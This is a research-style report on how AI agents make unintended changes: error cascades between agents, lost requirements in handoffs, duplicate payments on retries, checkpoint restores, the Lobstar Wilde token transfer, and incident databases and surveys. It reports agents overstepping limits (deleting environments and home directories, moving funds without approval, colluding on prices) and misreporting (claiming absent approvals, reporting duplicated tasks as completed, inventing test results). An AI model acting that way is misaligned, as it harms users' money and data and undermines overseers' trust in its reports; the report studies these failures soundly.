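A separate copy of Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated each run by filling in a 38-field form. The researchers did not measure how well these forms agree with human annotations, but they did compare where Claude and existing human labels placed the error in the 88 question-answering runs. Claude's choice was within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs. Overall, it was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. Some difference is expected because the human labels mark the decisive mistake, while Claude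 looked for the earliest one. The finding that errors start early seems fairly reliable, but the split between wrong decisions and fabrications is less so. Claude also judged that an independent reviewer who read the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs, but nobody reran the agents with such a reviewer.

A text search, which required no judgement from Claude, found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 hand-built runs. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of these 25 failures, so people looking for the cause would often have started in the wrong place.

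The agent that renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" was working in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm. Its run is not one of the 95 and, unlike them, made a lasting change to a shared system. Two of the agent's later observations contained evidence of its mistake, but it never acted on that evidence. Clearing the agent's memory would have removed its false belief that Alex had received the question, but would not have restored the account's old name.

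### Why long runs go wrong

If a task has N steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that every step succeeds is p^N, which gives a rough idea of how errors add up. At p = 0.99, that chance falls below one half at 69 steps.

Real steps are not independent, and agents can recover, so the formula may underestimate or overestimate a run's chance of success. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent's accuracy fell after researchers planted wrong outputs in its history. They offer a slightly more detailed model, in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, while a contaminated run returns to clean with probability r and fails with probability b.

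With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, a run that never recovers has about a 10% chance of avoiding failure for 100 steps. If it recovers with probability 0.25 at each step, the chance rises to about 60%. These numbers are illustrative, but the comparison suggests why ignored evidence matters so much. An agent can avoid failure for longer without making fewer mistakes if it corrects them before acting on them again.

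Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, based on 3,211 failed runs in which several agents discussed a problem over several rounds. Failures to correct errors and to handle disagreement outnumbered isolated mistakes in the first round. Many problems appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers, which suggests that adding agents can introduce errors as well as catch them.

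### What gets lost between agents

When one agent hands work to another, it usually sends a summary. *EAIR* (2026) describes 150 simulated business handoffs with ten models, in which a sales manager's remarks passed through several agents. The first summary left out the doubt the manager had expressed in 137 of 146 cases. Errors about the scope of the deal were much rarer, occurring in at most 3.3% of cases at any handoff.

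In 50 episodes, the customer database and the deal summary contradicted each other. The agent that had to merge them chose the version with the stronger commitment 41 times and the weaker one nine times. It never flagged the conflict, although it could have. In one recorded run, an agent noticed that an approval was missing and later sent an email claiming that the approval existed. A reader could discover the false claim by checking the database, but would need the earlier messages to see how it arose.

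Requirements can weaken in the same way. Suppose a first agent notes "Do not pay this supplier until the legal team has signed the contract," and a summary turns this into "The legal team has not yet signed." The second agent can accept that sentence as true and pay anyway. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such losses in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* by varying only the handoff after a first agent had correctly found the obstacle. The requirement survived every time when the second agent received it directly. When the handoff left the matter for somebody else to deal with, the requirement stopped blocking action in 76.7% of cases. Repeated summarising over several handoffs raised this to 97.2%.

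Messages can also arrive damaged or incomplete. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) deliberately introduced faults into messages between agents. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of that work, 21% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign. Teams in which agents could get the same information by another path still completed 53% of their tasks, compared with about 3% for teams arranged in a line or a hierarchy. Many business processes are arranged in a line, with each department waiting for the one before.

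### Agents with separate roles

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, built a test called EntCollabBench that resembles such a company. It has 11 agents in six departments, including IT, human resources and customer service. Each agent can use only the tools for its own role and must ask another agent for anything else. Some of the 300 tasks change records, and others require a decision under company policy.

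DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most tasks, at 62%. Among the larger firms' models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 53%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 48% and GPT-5.4 42%. Individual agents often did their own part correctly more than 80% of the time, so many of the failures occurred between agents. In three-stage workflows, 77% of runs were correct after the first stage, 61% after the second and 25% after the third.

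Routing caused many of the failures. Some agents never contacted the colleague whose help they needed, and others asked too soon. One agent told the testing agent to edit a file on a branch (a separate working copy of the code) before creating that branch, and never repeated the request afterward. In other cases, a developer agent created a file and then asked the testing agent to create the same file, which failed because the file already existed.

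Lost context was another common cause. An agent might ask the knowledge-base specialist to publish an article but leave the text out of the request. In one run, the specialist asked for the missing text, but the first agent had already finished. Another agent could not find the database code it was meant to copy and saved a file containing only a placeholder comment.

Agents also called the right tool with the wrong parameters. One agent left out the category when asked to create a "software" incident, so the system filed it under the default, "inquiry-help". An article was linked to a case as "suggested" when it should have been "applied". Another agent made up an identification number for an employee, Helen Zhou, and the record kept its old owner. Such errors can affect later steps because a business rule may use the category or the owner to decide where a case goes next.

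In one run, a small lookup error affected a whole workflow. The user asked for an update to an existing incident, INC_051, and then for related work from three other agents.

1. The first agent searched for "INC_051" with a tool that expected a different kind of number, and found nothing.
2. It concluded that the incident did not exist and created a new one, INC_101.
3. Other agents updated a personnel case, linked an article, sent an email and booked a meeting, all on the basis of INC_101.

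The original incident remained untouched. The agent wrote in its report that INC_101 had been "originally requested as INC_051", but listed this under completed work. Yu and colleagues found that several models used a new record in place of an old one in this way.

A different mistake had a milder result. A request mentioned Alice Carter and Bob Davis, then told the agent to name "the former" as the caller. GPT-5.4 searched for a person called "Former Former", found nobody and stopped. The whole workflow failed, but the agent had created no false records for others to use, so there was less to clean up than after a plausible workaround.

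EntCollabBench measures whether agents complete their work, and many runs failed because agents left something undone, so its failure rates are not rates of unintended change. Three language models also decided by majority vote whether each agent's work passed, although they had the differences in the databases as evidence.

### Documented and plausible cascades

The logs for INC_051 document a cascade, showing both the false record and the later actions that depended on it. It took place in a test system, which the researchers deleted after the run. The rules behind the clearance drop and the automatic approval exist in software and work as the papers describe, but researchers wrote or selected them to make a point.

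Other chains are plausible but have not been observed in a business. *Maat* (2026) describes scenarios built for its tests. In one, an agent invents a discount and another agent puts it on an invoice. In another, a wrong insurance figure leads to a payout with a coherent written explanation. Agents elsewhere have fabricated facts and accepted what an earlier agent told them, but that does not establish how often these steps occur together.

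Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collects problems reported by developers, including one in which the first agent "occasionally sends incorrect or malformed information" to the others. The reports concern software faults and do not mention business losses. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) includes an audit of a marketing agent deployed by an online retailer. The agent's usual success and violation rates looked reassuring, but there was still a high risk from actions that were acceptable by themselves but broke policy because of earlier steps. The paper's account of this risk does not describe harm to any customer.

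The closest real cases are two of the deletions described earlier. Deleting the DataTalks.Club database also deleted its automatic snapshots, because of an Amazon rule that Grigorev had not expected. At PocketOS, the restored copy lacked some newer customers, but Stripe kept billing them. Both effects went beyond the original command, but only by a step or two, and each case involved only one agent.

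None of these works gives good evidence of a longer chain, through several business rules or agents, that caused a measured loss at a named company. Such a case would be hard to recognise because the agent's tools would have reported success, and an audit log like the one in Mishra and colleagues' system would not show which rule was responsible. A company might find the incorrect record months later and assume a clerk had mistyped it.

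## What goes wrong when agents handle payments and orders?

Even a single agent making a simple payment can pay a supplier twice if it gets no reply to its request and sends it again. An idempotency key normally prevents this, but the agent may change the key if it rewrites the request.

### When no reply arrives

Suppose the furniture retailer's agent asks the bank to pay a supplier. After 30 seconds it has received nothing, and the connection closes with a timeout error. Any of these may have happened:

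- The request never reached the bank, and no money moved.
- The bank made the payment, but its confirmation got lost on the way back.
- The request is still in a queue, and the bank will make the payment in a minute or an hour.

The agent sees the same error whether the payment has gone through, never will, or is still in the queue. If it gives up, the supplier may go unpaid, and if it tries again, the retailer may pay twice. A careful clerk would check the account first. That works in the first two cases, but a queued payment doesn't show up in the account, so the clerk would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

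Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of the queued request. If the request is dead, an agent that means to finish the job must eventually resend it. A slow request looks the same as a dead one on every check until the payment appears, so the agent resends that too. Suppose the agent always finishes within T seconds of the timeout when the request is dead, and the account listing runs λ seconds behind. Then any request that takes effect more than T + λ seconds after the timeout leads to a duplicate. Waiting longer helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, and Li notes that few do.

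### How an idempotency key works

With an idempotency key, the sender doesn't need to know what happened to the first request.

1. Before sending anything, the retailer's software chooses a key for this payment and stores it.
2. It sends the key along with the request.
3. The bank looks up the key. If the key is new, the bank makes the payment and stores the result under that key.
4. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money.

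The software can now repeat the request until it gets an answer. Even if the original request is delayed and arrives after the repeat, it does no harm. Stripe, the payment company whose rules Li copied for the billing service in the tests, also rejects a request that reuses a key with different details, such as a new amount. Requests such as "set order 118 to cancelled" need no key because they have the same result however often they run, unlike "add £50 to this customer's credit".

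A key prevents duplicates only if the receiving service recognises it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 tasks to two small open models and dropped the confirmation after each change had gone through. Under a policy of retrying after any error, 53% of trials produced a duplicate. Adding a key to every request lowered this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 tasks used a service that recognised keys. Two of those three tasks involved money, and in them keys cut duplicate subscription renewals from 60% of trials to none and duplicate wire transfers from 35% to none. Both models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, are far weaker than the ones companies now use, so the 53% is weak evidence of how often current agents would create duplicates.

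### How current agents handle a timeout

Li's tests are a better guide to current agents. They cover nine models available in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents billed customers, sent emails and started software releases in six simulated services, while Li's software introduced faults and recorded every effect. The table shows how often a fault led to a duplicate. It leaves out one older model that completed only part of the test.

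| What happened to the request | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Carried out, but the server reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| Still on its way when the agent saw a timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| Delivered twice by the network | 74% | 75% |

The stronger models usually checked before trying again, which almost eliminated duplicates after a lost reply. Checking did not prevent duplicates from slow requests, which took effect after 90 seconds. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still caused a duplicate. If the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success message and has no reason to check, so only a key on the original request can prevent the duplicate.

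Li also tried forcing agents to wait before checking. When every slow request took exactly 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged up to two hours, an hour's wait gave the right result in only 84%, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Agents created duplicates in 13% of faulty runs on services that offered no way to check, compared with about 30% on services that did. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator.

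Keys made the largest difference. When Li let every service accept them, agents supplied one in 98% of runs without being told to, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated a slow request with its original key 432 times, and none of these repeats caused a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates came from 56 cases in which the first attempt had no key. In two other cases, the agent made up a new key for the second attempt, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced a duplicate.

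All these percentages apply to runs with a deliberate fault, and agents caused no duplicates in the runs without one. But the instructions also asked for every action to happen exactly once, which an employee would seldom think to write. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could have resolved. Results also worsened when Li had the harness, the software around the model, silently repeat failed requests, as many programs do by default. The share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

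An employee would probably not learn about a duplicate from the agent. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them.

### A €12,000 invoice

When a request fails, a conventional program resends an identical stored copy, whereas an agent writes a new one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new text can differ even with the model's randomness set to zero, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the model's output.

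This matters if the harness derives the key from the request's text. Programmers often do this with a hash, a function that turns any text into a short code. Changing one character of the text produces an unrelated code. In this invented example, the retailer owes a supplier €12,000 on invoice 2291. The first request times out after the bank has paid, and the agent writes a second one.

| | First request | Second request |
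|---|---|---|
| Description | "Invoice 2291, oak panels" | "Oak panels, inv. 2291" |
| Key made from the text | a41f | 7c09 |
| Key made from the invoice number | pay-2291 | pay-2291 |

If the key is made from the text, the two requests have different keys and the bank pays the €12,000 twice. A key made from the invoice number stays the same, so the bank recognises the second request and pays only once. But a bank that followed Stripe's rule would reject the second request because its description has changed, and the agent might conclude that the payment had failed. It is safer for the harness to save the first request and resend it unchanged.

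A key made from the supplier, the amount and the date would also stay the same if the wording changed. But if the supplier delivered two identical loads on the same day and issued invoices 2291 and 2292 for €12,000 each, both payments would get the same key. The bank would treat the second payment as a repeat, return the first payment's confirmation and send no more money. The agent would report both invoices as paid, although the supplier was still owed €12,000.

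An invoice number in the key distinguishes these two payments, but not instalments on the same invoice. If the retailer pays invoice 2291 in two instalments of €6,000, the key must also include the instalment number. The harness should take the invoice number from the accounting system, because an agent that misreads a scanned invoice would create a new key. An agent that checks for payment by reading through the account's transactions may also find €12,000 paid to the right supplier and wrongly conclude that invoice 2292 is settled.

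### Payments repeated after a restore

Many harnesses save a copy of an agent's progress at intervals, called a checkpoint, so that the agent can continue after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's own record of its work but not the bank's records. If the agent paid an invoice after the last checkpoint and then crashed, the restored agent still has that payment on its to-do list. Wang and colleagues cite two papers that tested what happens in this situation.

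Zheng and colleagues set up a simulated bank that detected repeated transfers by their reference numbers. Their agent, Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B, made up its own reference for each transfer. After a restore, it made up a different reference for the same transfer, so the bank paid again in all ten trials. In ten trials without a restore, the bank never paid twice. The paper is mainly about a dishonest payee who crashes the agent on purpose, but an accidental crash at the same moment would have the same effect.

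They also collected complaints about repeated actions from users of 12 agent products. CrewAI users reported that a team of agents had run twice and sent its emails again, and n8n users reported that retries had repeated charges. These complaints show that the fault occurs outside the laboratory, but not how much money anyone lost.

Changing when the checkpoint is saved did not fix this in tests by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026). *Safe to Resume?* reports their results for 30 payment workflows, each interrupted between the payment and the record of it. When the agent paid first, recovery failed in 28 of the 30 because the restored agent had no record of having paid. When it recorded the payment first, recovery failed in 29 because the restored agent treated the invoice as already paid and skipped it. The results were similar for messages and for creating or changing cloud resources.

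Wu and colleagues placed every interruption at the worst moment, so these numbers don't measure how often restores go wrong in practice. They also examined 1,735 runs of standard agent tests on five products. In 40 runs (2.3%), a restore left an outside effect in place but removed it from the agent's record. But most of the tests involved local files and databases, and few made lasting changes to an outside service.

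A key based on the invoice number protects against the repeated payment because the restored agent's harness can work out the same key, whereas a reference the model invented is lost with the rest of its recent memory. The key doesn't help if the restored agent skips an invoice. Researchers have also built transaction systems that keep a separate record of an agent's outside actions.

### Correct once, but wrong

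An idempotency key doesn't check whether a payment is correct. If an agent refunds £500 to a customer who was due £50, the key ensures only that the customer gets the £500 once. The bank is unlikely to catch the error, because the account is valid and the amount is ordinary.

An agent can order the wrong amount by confusing units. Suppose the retailer needs 400 screws and its supplier sells them in boxes of 200. If the agent enters "400" in the quantity field, it orders 80,000 screws. The order form accepts the number and the confirmation shows the same one, so neither flags the mistake.

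An agent can also pay the wrong person or refund the wrong transaction. In one of Li's tasks, the agent must refund a duplicate charge and leave the original in place. The two charges look almost identical, and an agent that refunds the original damages a record it should have kept. In an order system, an agent might have to choose between two suppliers with similar names, and a payment to either would look normal.

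Agents may also buy something against instructions. If one agent hands off a task vaguely, as in Sun and colleagues' tests, another might place an order that was supposed to wait for legal approval. The supplier would receive a valid order from an account with permission to buy.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

The best-known wrong payment by an agent happened in a personal experiment. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde an X account, a wallet containing about $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL, and the task of turning that money into $1 million. According to ForkLog, strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR and arranged for the agent's wallet to receive the fees. The wallet also held about 5% of all LOBSTAR tokens, which ForkLog describes as a gift from strangers.

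On Sunday 22 February, a user called Treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, a little over $300, for treatment. The agent sent him 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens, then posted that it had "accidentally" sent him its "entire holdings".

HodlFM valued the tokens at $441,788, while ForkLog put them at about $250,000. Both figures multiply the number of tokens by a rapidly changing market price. The same tokens would have been worth about $200,000 and $580,000 at the two prices HodlFM quotes for the following period, $0.0038 and $0.011. The recipient sold them all about 15 minutes after receiving them and got roughly $40,000, because there were too few buyers for such a large amount. For the same reason, Pash could hardly have sold them for $441,788.

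One explanation is a unit error. Another X user, Branch, calculated that 4 SOL was then worth 52,439 LOBSTAR tokens, and the agent sent 52.439 million, a thousand times as many. Blockchain software stores amounts as whole numbers of a token's smallest unit. LOBSTAR has six decimal places, so one token is 1,000,000 units. If the software converted the amount as though LOBSTAR had nine, it would send a thousand times the intended amount.

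*The Lobstar Wilde Incident*, an article on the blog of the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, summarises a retrospective that Pash posted on X on 23 February. In Pash's account, the agent lost the record of its conversation after a crash and no longer accounted for a creator's allocation of tokens already in the wallet, presumably the gift. It therefore used the wrong balance when it tried to make a small donation. But the article also blames a decimal error, and treats the two causes as parts of the same explanation.

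Pash's explanation better accounts for the agent reportedly sending every LOBSTAR token it had. A thousandfold error would have emptied the wallet exactly only by coincidence, but an agent that thought it owned a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens might well have decided to give them all away. Branch's calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the price was moving so fast that the number of tokens worth 4 SOL changed from minute to minute. A log of the agent's balance checks and transfer request would settle the question, but the published accounts don't include one.

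Some observers suspected a publicity stunt because the token's price rose afterwards, but HodlFM found no confirmation. The case shows that an agent with a wallet can send a hugely wrong amount in one step. It is weaker evidence about companies, which don't normally let an agent donate to strangers on social media.

### Simulated and real shops

Researchers have also let agents run whole businesses, usually simulated ones. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, an agent runs a vending machine, a job made up of simple tasks. Some runs by the best models of the time beat the human baseline, but the models' results varied more than a person's would. Wang and colleagues report that every model had runs that collapsed after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. The collapses didn't coincide with the agent's working memory filling up.

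Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the test from its developer, Andon Labs. It lasts a simulated year, includes dishonest suppliers and delays, and averages each model's result over five runs. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported on a further version in which three models ran competing machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models also began coordinating their prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. More capable models have come out since then.

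A final balance is a poor measure of unintended orders, because an agent could order the wrong stock several times and still finish ahead if its other decisions made enough money. According to *AutoVend* (2026), agents in newer tests set in online shops and a supermarket are also scored mainly by the money they accumulate. The price agreement is a clearer example of an action outside an agent's authority. A shop owner who asked for higher profits would probably not expect the agent to negotiate minimum prices with competitors.

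In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic let a model run a small real shop. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase made no profit, partly because customers could exploit the model's willingness to give discounts. Results improved in the second phase, but the companies had changed the model, its instructions, its tools and its division of work at once, so nobody can tell which change helped.

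### After an outage

A service failure can leave many requests unanswered at once. Microsoft 365 had an outage of about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026. Microsoft attributed it to a software fault, and no AI agent caused it. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* uses the outage to discuss what agents should do when a connection returns. After Microsoft began restoring service, the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online counters closed over the weekend, checked them, and reopened them one by one.

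An organisation with agents would also need to reconcile its work by comparing its list of unfinished requests with the records of the banks and suppliers they were sent to. Suppose the retailer's agent had sent 40 orders and received no confirmation before the connection failed. According to the suppliers' records, 31 arrived. Employees placed four of the other nine by telephone during the outage. Only five orders still need sending, so resending all 40 would create 35 duplicates.

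Idempotency keys would catch the 31 repeats if the suppliers support the keys and still have them on file. Services may keep keys for only a limited time, and a day-long outage could last longer than that. The keys would not catch the four telephone orders, because employees placed them without keys. Even the last five need care, because a request missing from a supplier's records may still be in a queue.

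Some approvals may also have lapsed in the meantime. Eurasia Review therefore recommends letting an agent read records and prepare orders after an outage, but not spend money until somebody has checked the unfinished work. It also suggests a test for companies buying such a system. In the test, the supplier accepts an order without confirming it, an employee verifies the order by another route, and the company then restores the agent's connection. The system passes if the next shift can work out what happened and the supplier ends up with exactly one order.

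## How common is this damage in practice?

Nobody can yet say how often agents make unintended changes. Calculating a rate requires both the number of harmful changes and the number of tasks or actions that agents carried out, and no public source gives both. Researchers have several collections of complaints and news stories, plus a few surveys, which together document hundreds of cases, mostly from programming.

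### Complaints about coding tools

The most detailed collection comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report software faults in posts called issues. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, gathered 16,586 issues about 13 AI coding models and tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described harm during ordinary, non-malicious use, leaving 789. Three people read those and confirmed 547, discarding setup problems, feature requests and bugs that had done no damage.

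| Consequence | Incidents | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| System degradation, such as crashes | 411 | 75% |
| Data loss | 170 | 31% |
| Security breach | 101 | 18% |
| Financial loss | 48 | 9% |
| Loss of a working feature | 18 | 3% |
| Legal or compliance risk | 11 | 2% |

One incident can have several consequences, so the rows overlap. Some of the 547 incidents involve insecure code or an agent's false claim to have finished a job, rather than an unintended state change. The category closest to unintended state changes is permanent deletion without authorisation, with 134 incidents. The most common category is breaking an explicit instruction, with 221.

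Al Hasan and Biswas rated 176 incidents as high severity and 150 as critical. High means the damage is repairable with a lot of manual work, and critical means it is immediate and irreversible. Critical damage can still be quite small for a business, such as the $2,400 wasted in one of their examples.

In that case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up resources on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for 35 megabytes of development data. The agent didn't check how much data there was or what the options cost. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated several other resources, and it gave no warning. Six months later the developer found a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. In a company with a large cloud bill, an extra $375 a month might have gone unnoticed.

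Bug fixing and setup or configuration account for over 65% of the incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that failures increase with an agent's power to change things, but programmers may just give agents these jobs most often. Their severity ratings are better evidence, because they don't depend on how common each job is. About two thirds of the failures in bug fixing and in setup were high or critical, compared with less than half in documentation and in optimisation.

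The analysis of causes is weaker because some of it relies on what agents wrote when users confronted them, such as an admission of "taking shortcuts". These admissions are no more reliable here than they were at Replit or PocketOS.

### Damage to files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers only damage to files, but it draws on sources beyond GitHub, including social media and product forums. It examines 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 involved actual harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrating any harm.

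The impact figures combine the 158 cases of harm with the 49 demonstrated attacks, so attacks make up almost a quarter of the evidence. Writing to files, including overwriting them, accounted for 44% of the operations, deletion for 39% and leaking secrets for 17%. The share of leaks would probably be lower without the attacks.

In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the folder the agent was working in. One agent tried to fix a missing header file and removed the user's entire set of programming tools. Another tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" also stands for that directory on many systems.

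In 68% of the cases where a report showed the agent's reaction to the damage, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and made false statements, such as invented test results, in the other 11%. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, though a public report can't show whether the agent had the correct information at the time.

Users did much better, and 83% noticed the harm immediately. The true share is almost certainly lower, because users can't report harm they haven't noticed. In 8% of cases, the affected user never found out, and security researchers reported the harm.

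Users lost some or all of the data for good in 40% of the cases with a known outcome, recovered it easily in 31%, and needed considerable effort to recover it in 29%. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower than 40%, because someone who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to post about it.

### One event, many reports

Public databases cover a wider range of harm than the coding studies. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository collect publicly reported cases in which AI caused harm or controversy. On 17 June 2026 they held 1,505 and 2,249 records respectively, many of them about matters such as invented newspaper articles or abusive chatbots. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found 695 incidents involving agents, but its definition of agents includes chatbots and voice assistants. The system was acting largely by itself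 in only 242 of those incidents.

The AI Incident Database records incidents separately from the reports about them. Incident 1442 is an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. Kiro, one of Amazon's own coding agents, deleted and rebuilt a live environment, and a service that customers use to track their costs went down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. Amazon blamed user error in setting permissions. The database lists five reports under this incident, so anyone counting reports would count the outage five times. One of them, *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), is a personal blog post that retells the outage and draws lessons from it.

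The OECD's monitor does this sorting automatically. It takes its stories from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then classify each event as an incident, which involves actual harm, or a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor adds new articles to an event for four days. Later articles will probably become a separate event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The automatic labels can also be wrong. The OECD's entry on PocketOS lists "Real estate" among the affected industries, although the company's customers rent out cars.

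*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records dated from 2022 to September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged duplicates by hand. More than half of the records (285) describe security flaws or research demonstrations, and only five of these involved real harm. In 92 records, something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of these involved real harm. Those 92 cover physical machines as well as software agents, and only 38 involve generative AI systems that acted themselves. Of those 38, 34 involved real harm.

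One team found 34 harmful cases that involved no attacker, another found 158 cases of damage to files, and a third confirmed 547 failures of coding tools. The differences between these counts are weak evidence about how agents behave, because the teams used different sources and definitions. Adding the counts together would be more misleading still, because well-known cases would be counted more than once. Replit's deletion of SaaStr's data, for example, is in both the registry and the collection by Wang, Zhu and colleagues.

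The overlap between two lists can sometimes reveal how much both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared 20 records from AIAAIC with 16 from the AI Incident Database, all with "agent" in the title, and only six events appeared in both. The fish calculation would give a total of

20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53 events.

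But it assumes that the two databases pick up incidents independently. Both rely on the press, so they include the same famous deletions and miss the same unreported ones, and the true total is probably much higher than 53. Kumar and colleagues likewise warn that they can't use duplicates in their own sources to work out how many events nobody disclosed.

### Cyera's 188 cases

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports 344 verified cases, including 188 in which an agent harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Researchers at Cyera, a security company, identified the cases by gathering 7,246 public records, sorting them with a language model and reviewing the results by hand. Cyera sells a product for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

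The method is clear up to that point, but the results are hard to follow. Elsewhere, the article defines the 188 differently, as cases that involved live company systems. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 and match neither total. The article also mentions three separate incidents of runaway agents that each cost $47,000. These could be different incidents with the same cost, or one story that changed slightly with each retelling.

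The examples are more useful than the total because several include a GitHub issue number that readers can look up. In one example, a user told Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position. Without the user's approval, the agent moved about 1,446 USDT (roughly $1,446), nearly the whole balance, from the user's ordinary trading wallet to their futures wallet.

### What the counts leave out

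Even a complete list of failures could mislead without a count of all the tasks agents carried out. If one tool has 200 confirmed failures in ten million tasks and another has 20 in 100,000, the second fails ten times as often.

The same problem affects trends. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise partly to wider use of coding agents, which could explain much of it. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Complaints could therefore double even if each agent were as reliable as before.

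Programming dominates these collections partly because agents are used so heavily for it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, and The Decoder reports that software engineering made up nearly half of the agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public interface. About half of the calls were for other work, yet wrong refunds and altered customer records hardly appear in the collections. This may be because programmers can report a lost folder on a tool's public complaints page, whereas an accountant who finds a duplicate payment will more likely call the supplier.

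Companies may also keep quiet because an announcement could worry customers, or because a mistake fixed the same afternoon may not seem worth disclosing. Based on conversations with Cyera's customers, Halamish and Tokarev believe the public sees only a fraction of cases. Cyera is a security vendor and would benefit from that being true, but Al Hasan and Biswas also expect public GitHub pages to underrepresent large companies and failures resolved internally.

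Finally, people who report incidents often leave out the exact request, sometimes for privacy, so a reader can't always tell whether the agent exceeded its instructions or followed careless ones. People are also more likely to post about a dramatic loss than about a wrong field in a customer record. The collections therefore probably miss most unintended changes and make the typical one look more severe than it is.

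### Surveys and company disclosures

Surveys can measure the share of organisations affected, but not the share of agent actions that go wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Claw Times reports that 65% of organisations had experienced at least one security incident caused by an agent in the previous 12 months. Of those, 41% had seen unintended actions in business processes and 35% had lost money. Multiplying these percentages suggests that about 27% of all the organisations had seen unintended actions and 23% had lost money.

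These may be the closest figures to a rate, but they are rough. A firm where an agent sent one wrong refund counts the same as a firm where it happens every week. "Security incident" can include attacks, and the answers depend on what each respondent knew and remembered. According to The Paypers, the security company Token Security commissioned the survey, and no respondent reported an incident without a material effect on the business. Respondents may therefore have counted only serious incidents and left out small mistakes.

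In an earlier survey by the same body, with 445 responses, 53% of organisations reported that agents had exceeded their permitted scope. Claw Times calls this figure a "scope violation rate", which could be misread as meaning that agents overstep in half of their tasks. Zenity, another security company, commissioned the survey and helped write the questions.

AI developers have better data because they can count their agents' runs. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and got about 1,000 moderate alerts. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests, and an alert doesn't mean that anything was damaged.

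### Agents compared with people

None of these collections or surveys compares agents with people doing the same work. People also delete the wrong records and pay invoices twice, so a company deciding whether to use an agent needs to know whether agents or people make more mistakes, and how bad those mistakes are. It can't learn this from complaints, because a programmer may post on GitHub when Claude Code deletes a folder but is much less likely to post when a colleague deletes one.

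A single company could measure both rates. The furniture retailer, for example, could check a random sample of 3,000 of its agent's order changes against what the customer or employee had wanted. If it found no mistakes, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, since the upper limit after n checks with no mistakes is roughly 3/n. It could then check 3,000 changes by its staff in the same way for comparison. But a sample of this size would probably miss a rare disaster. If the agent made 100,000 changes in a year and one of them wiped the order table, the sample would have only a 3% chance of including it.

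## How do agents perform when tests check every change they make?

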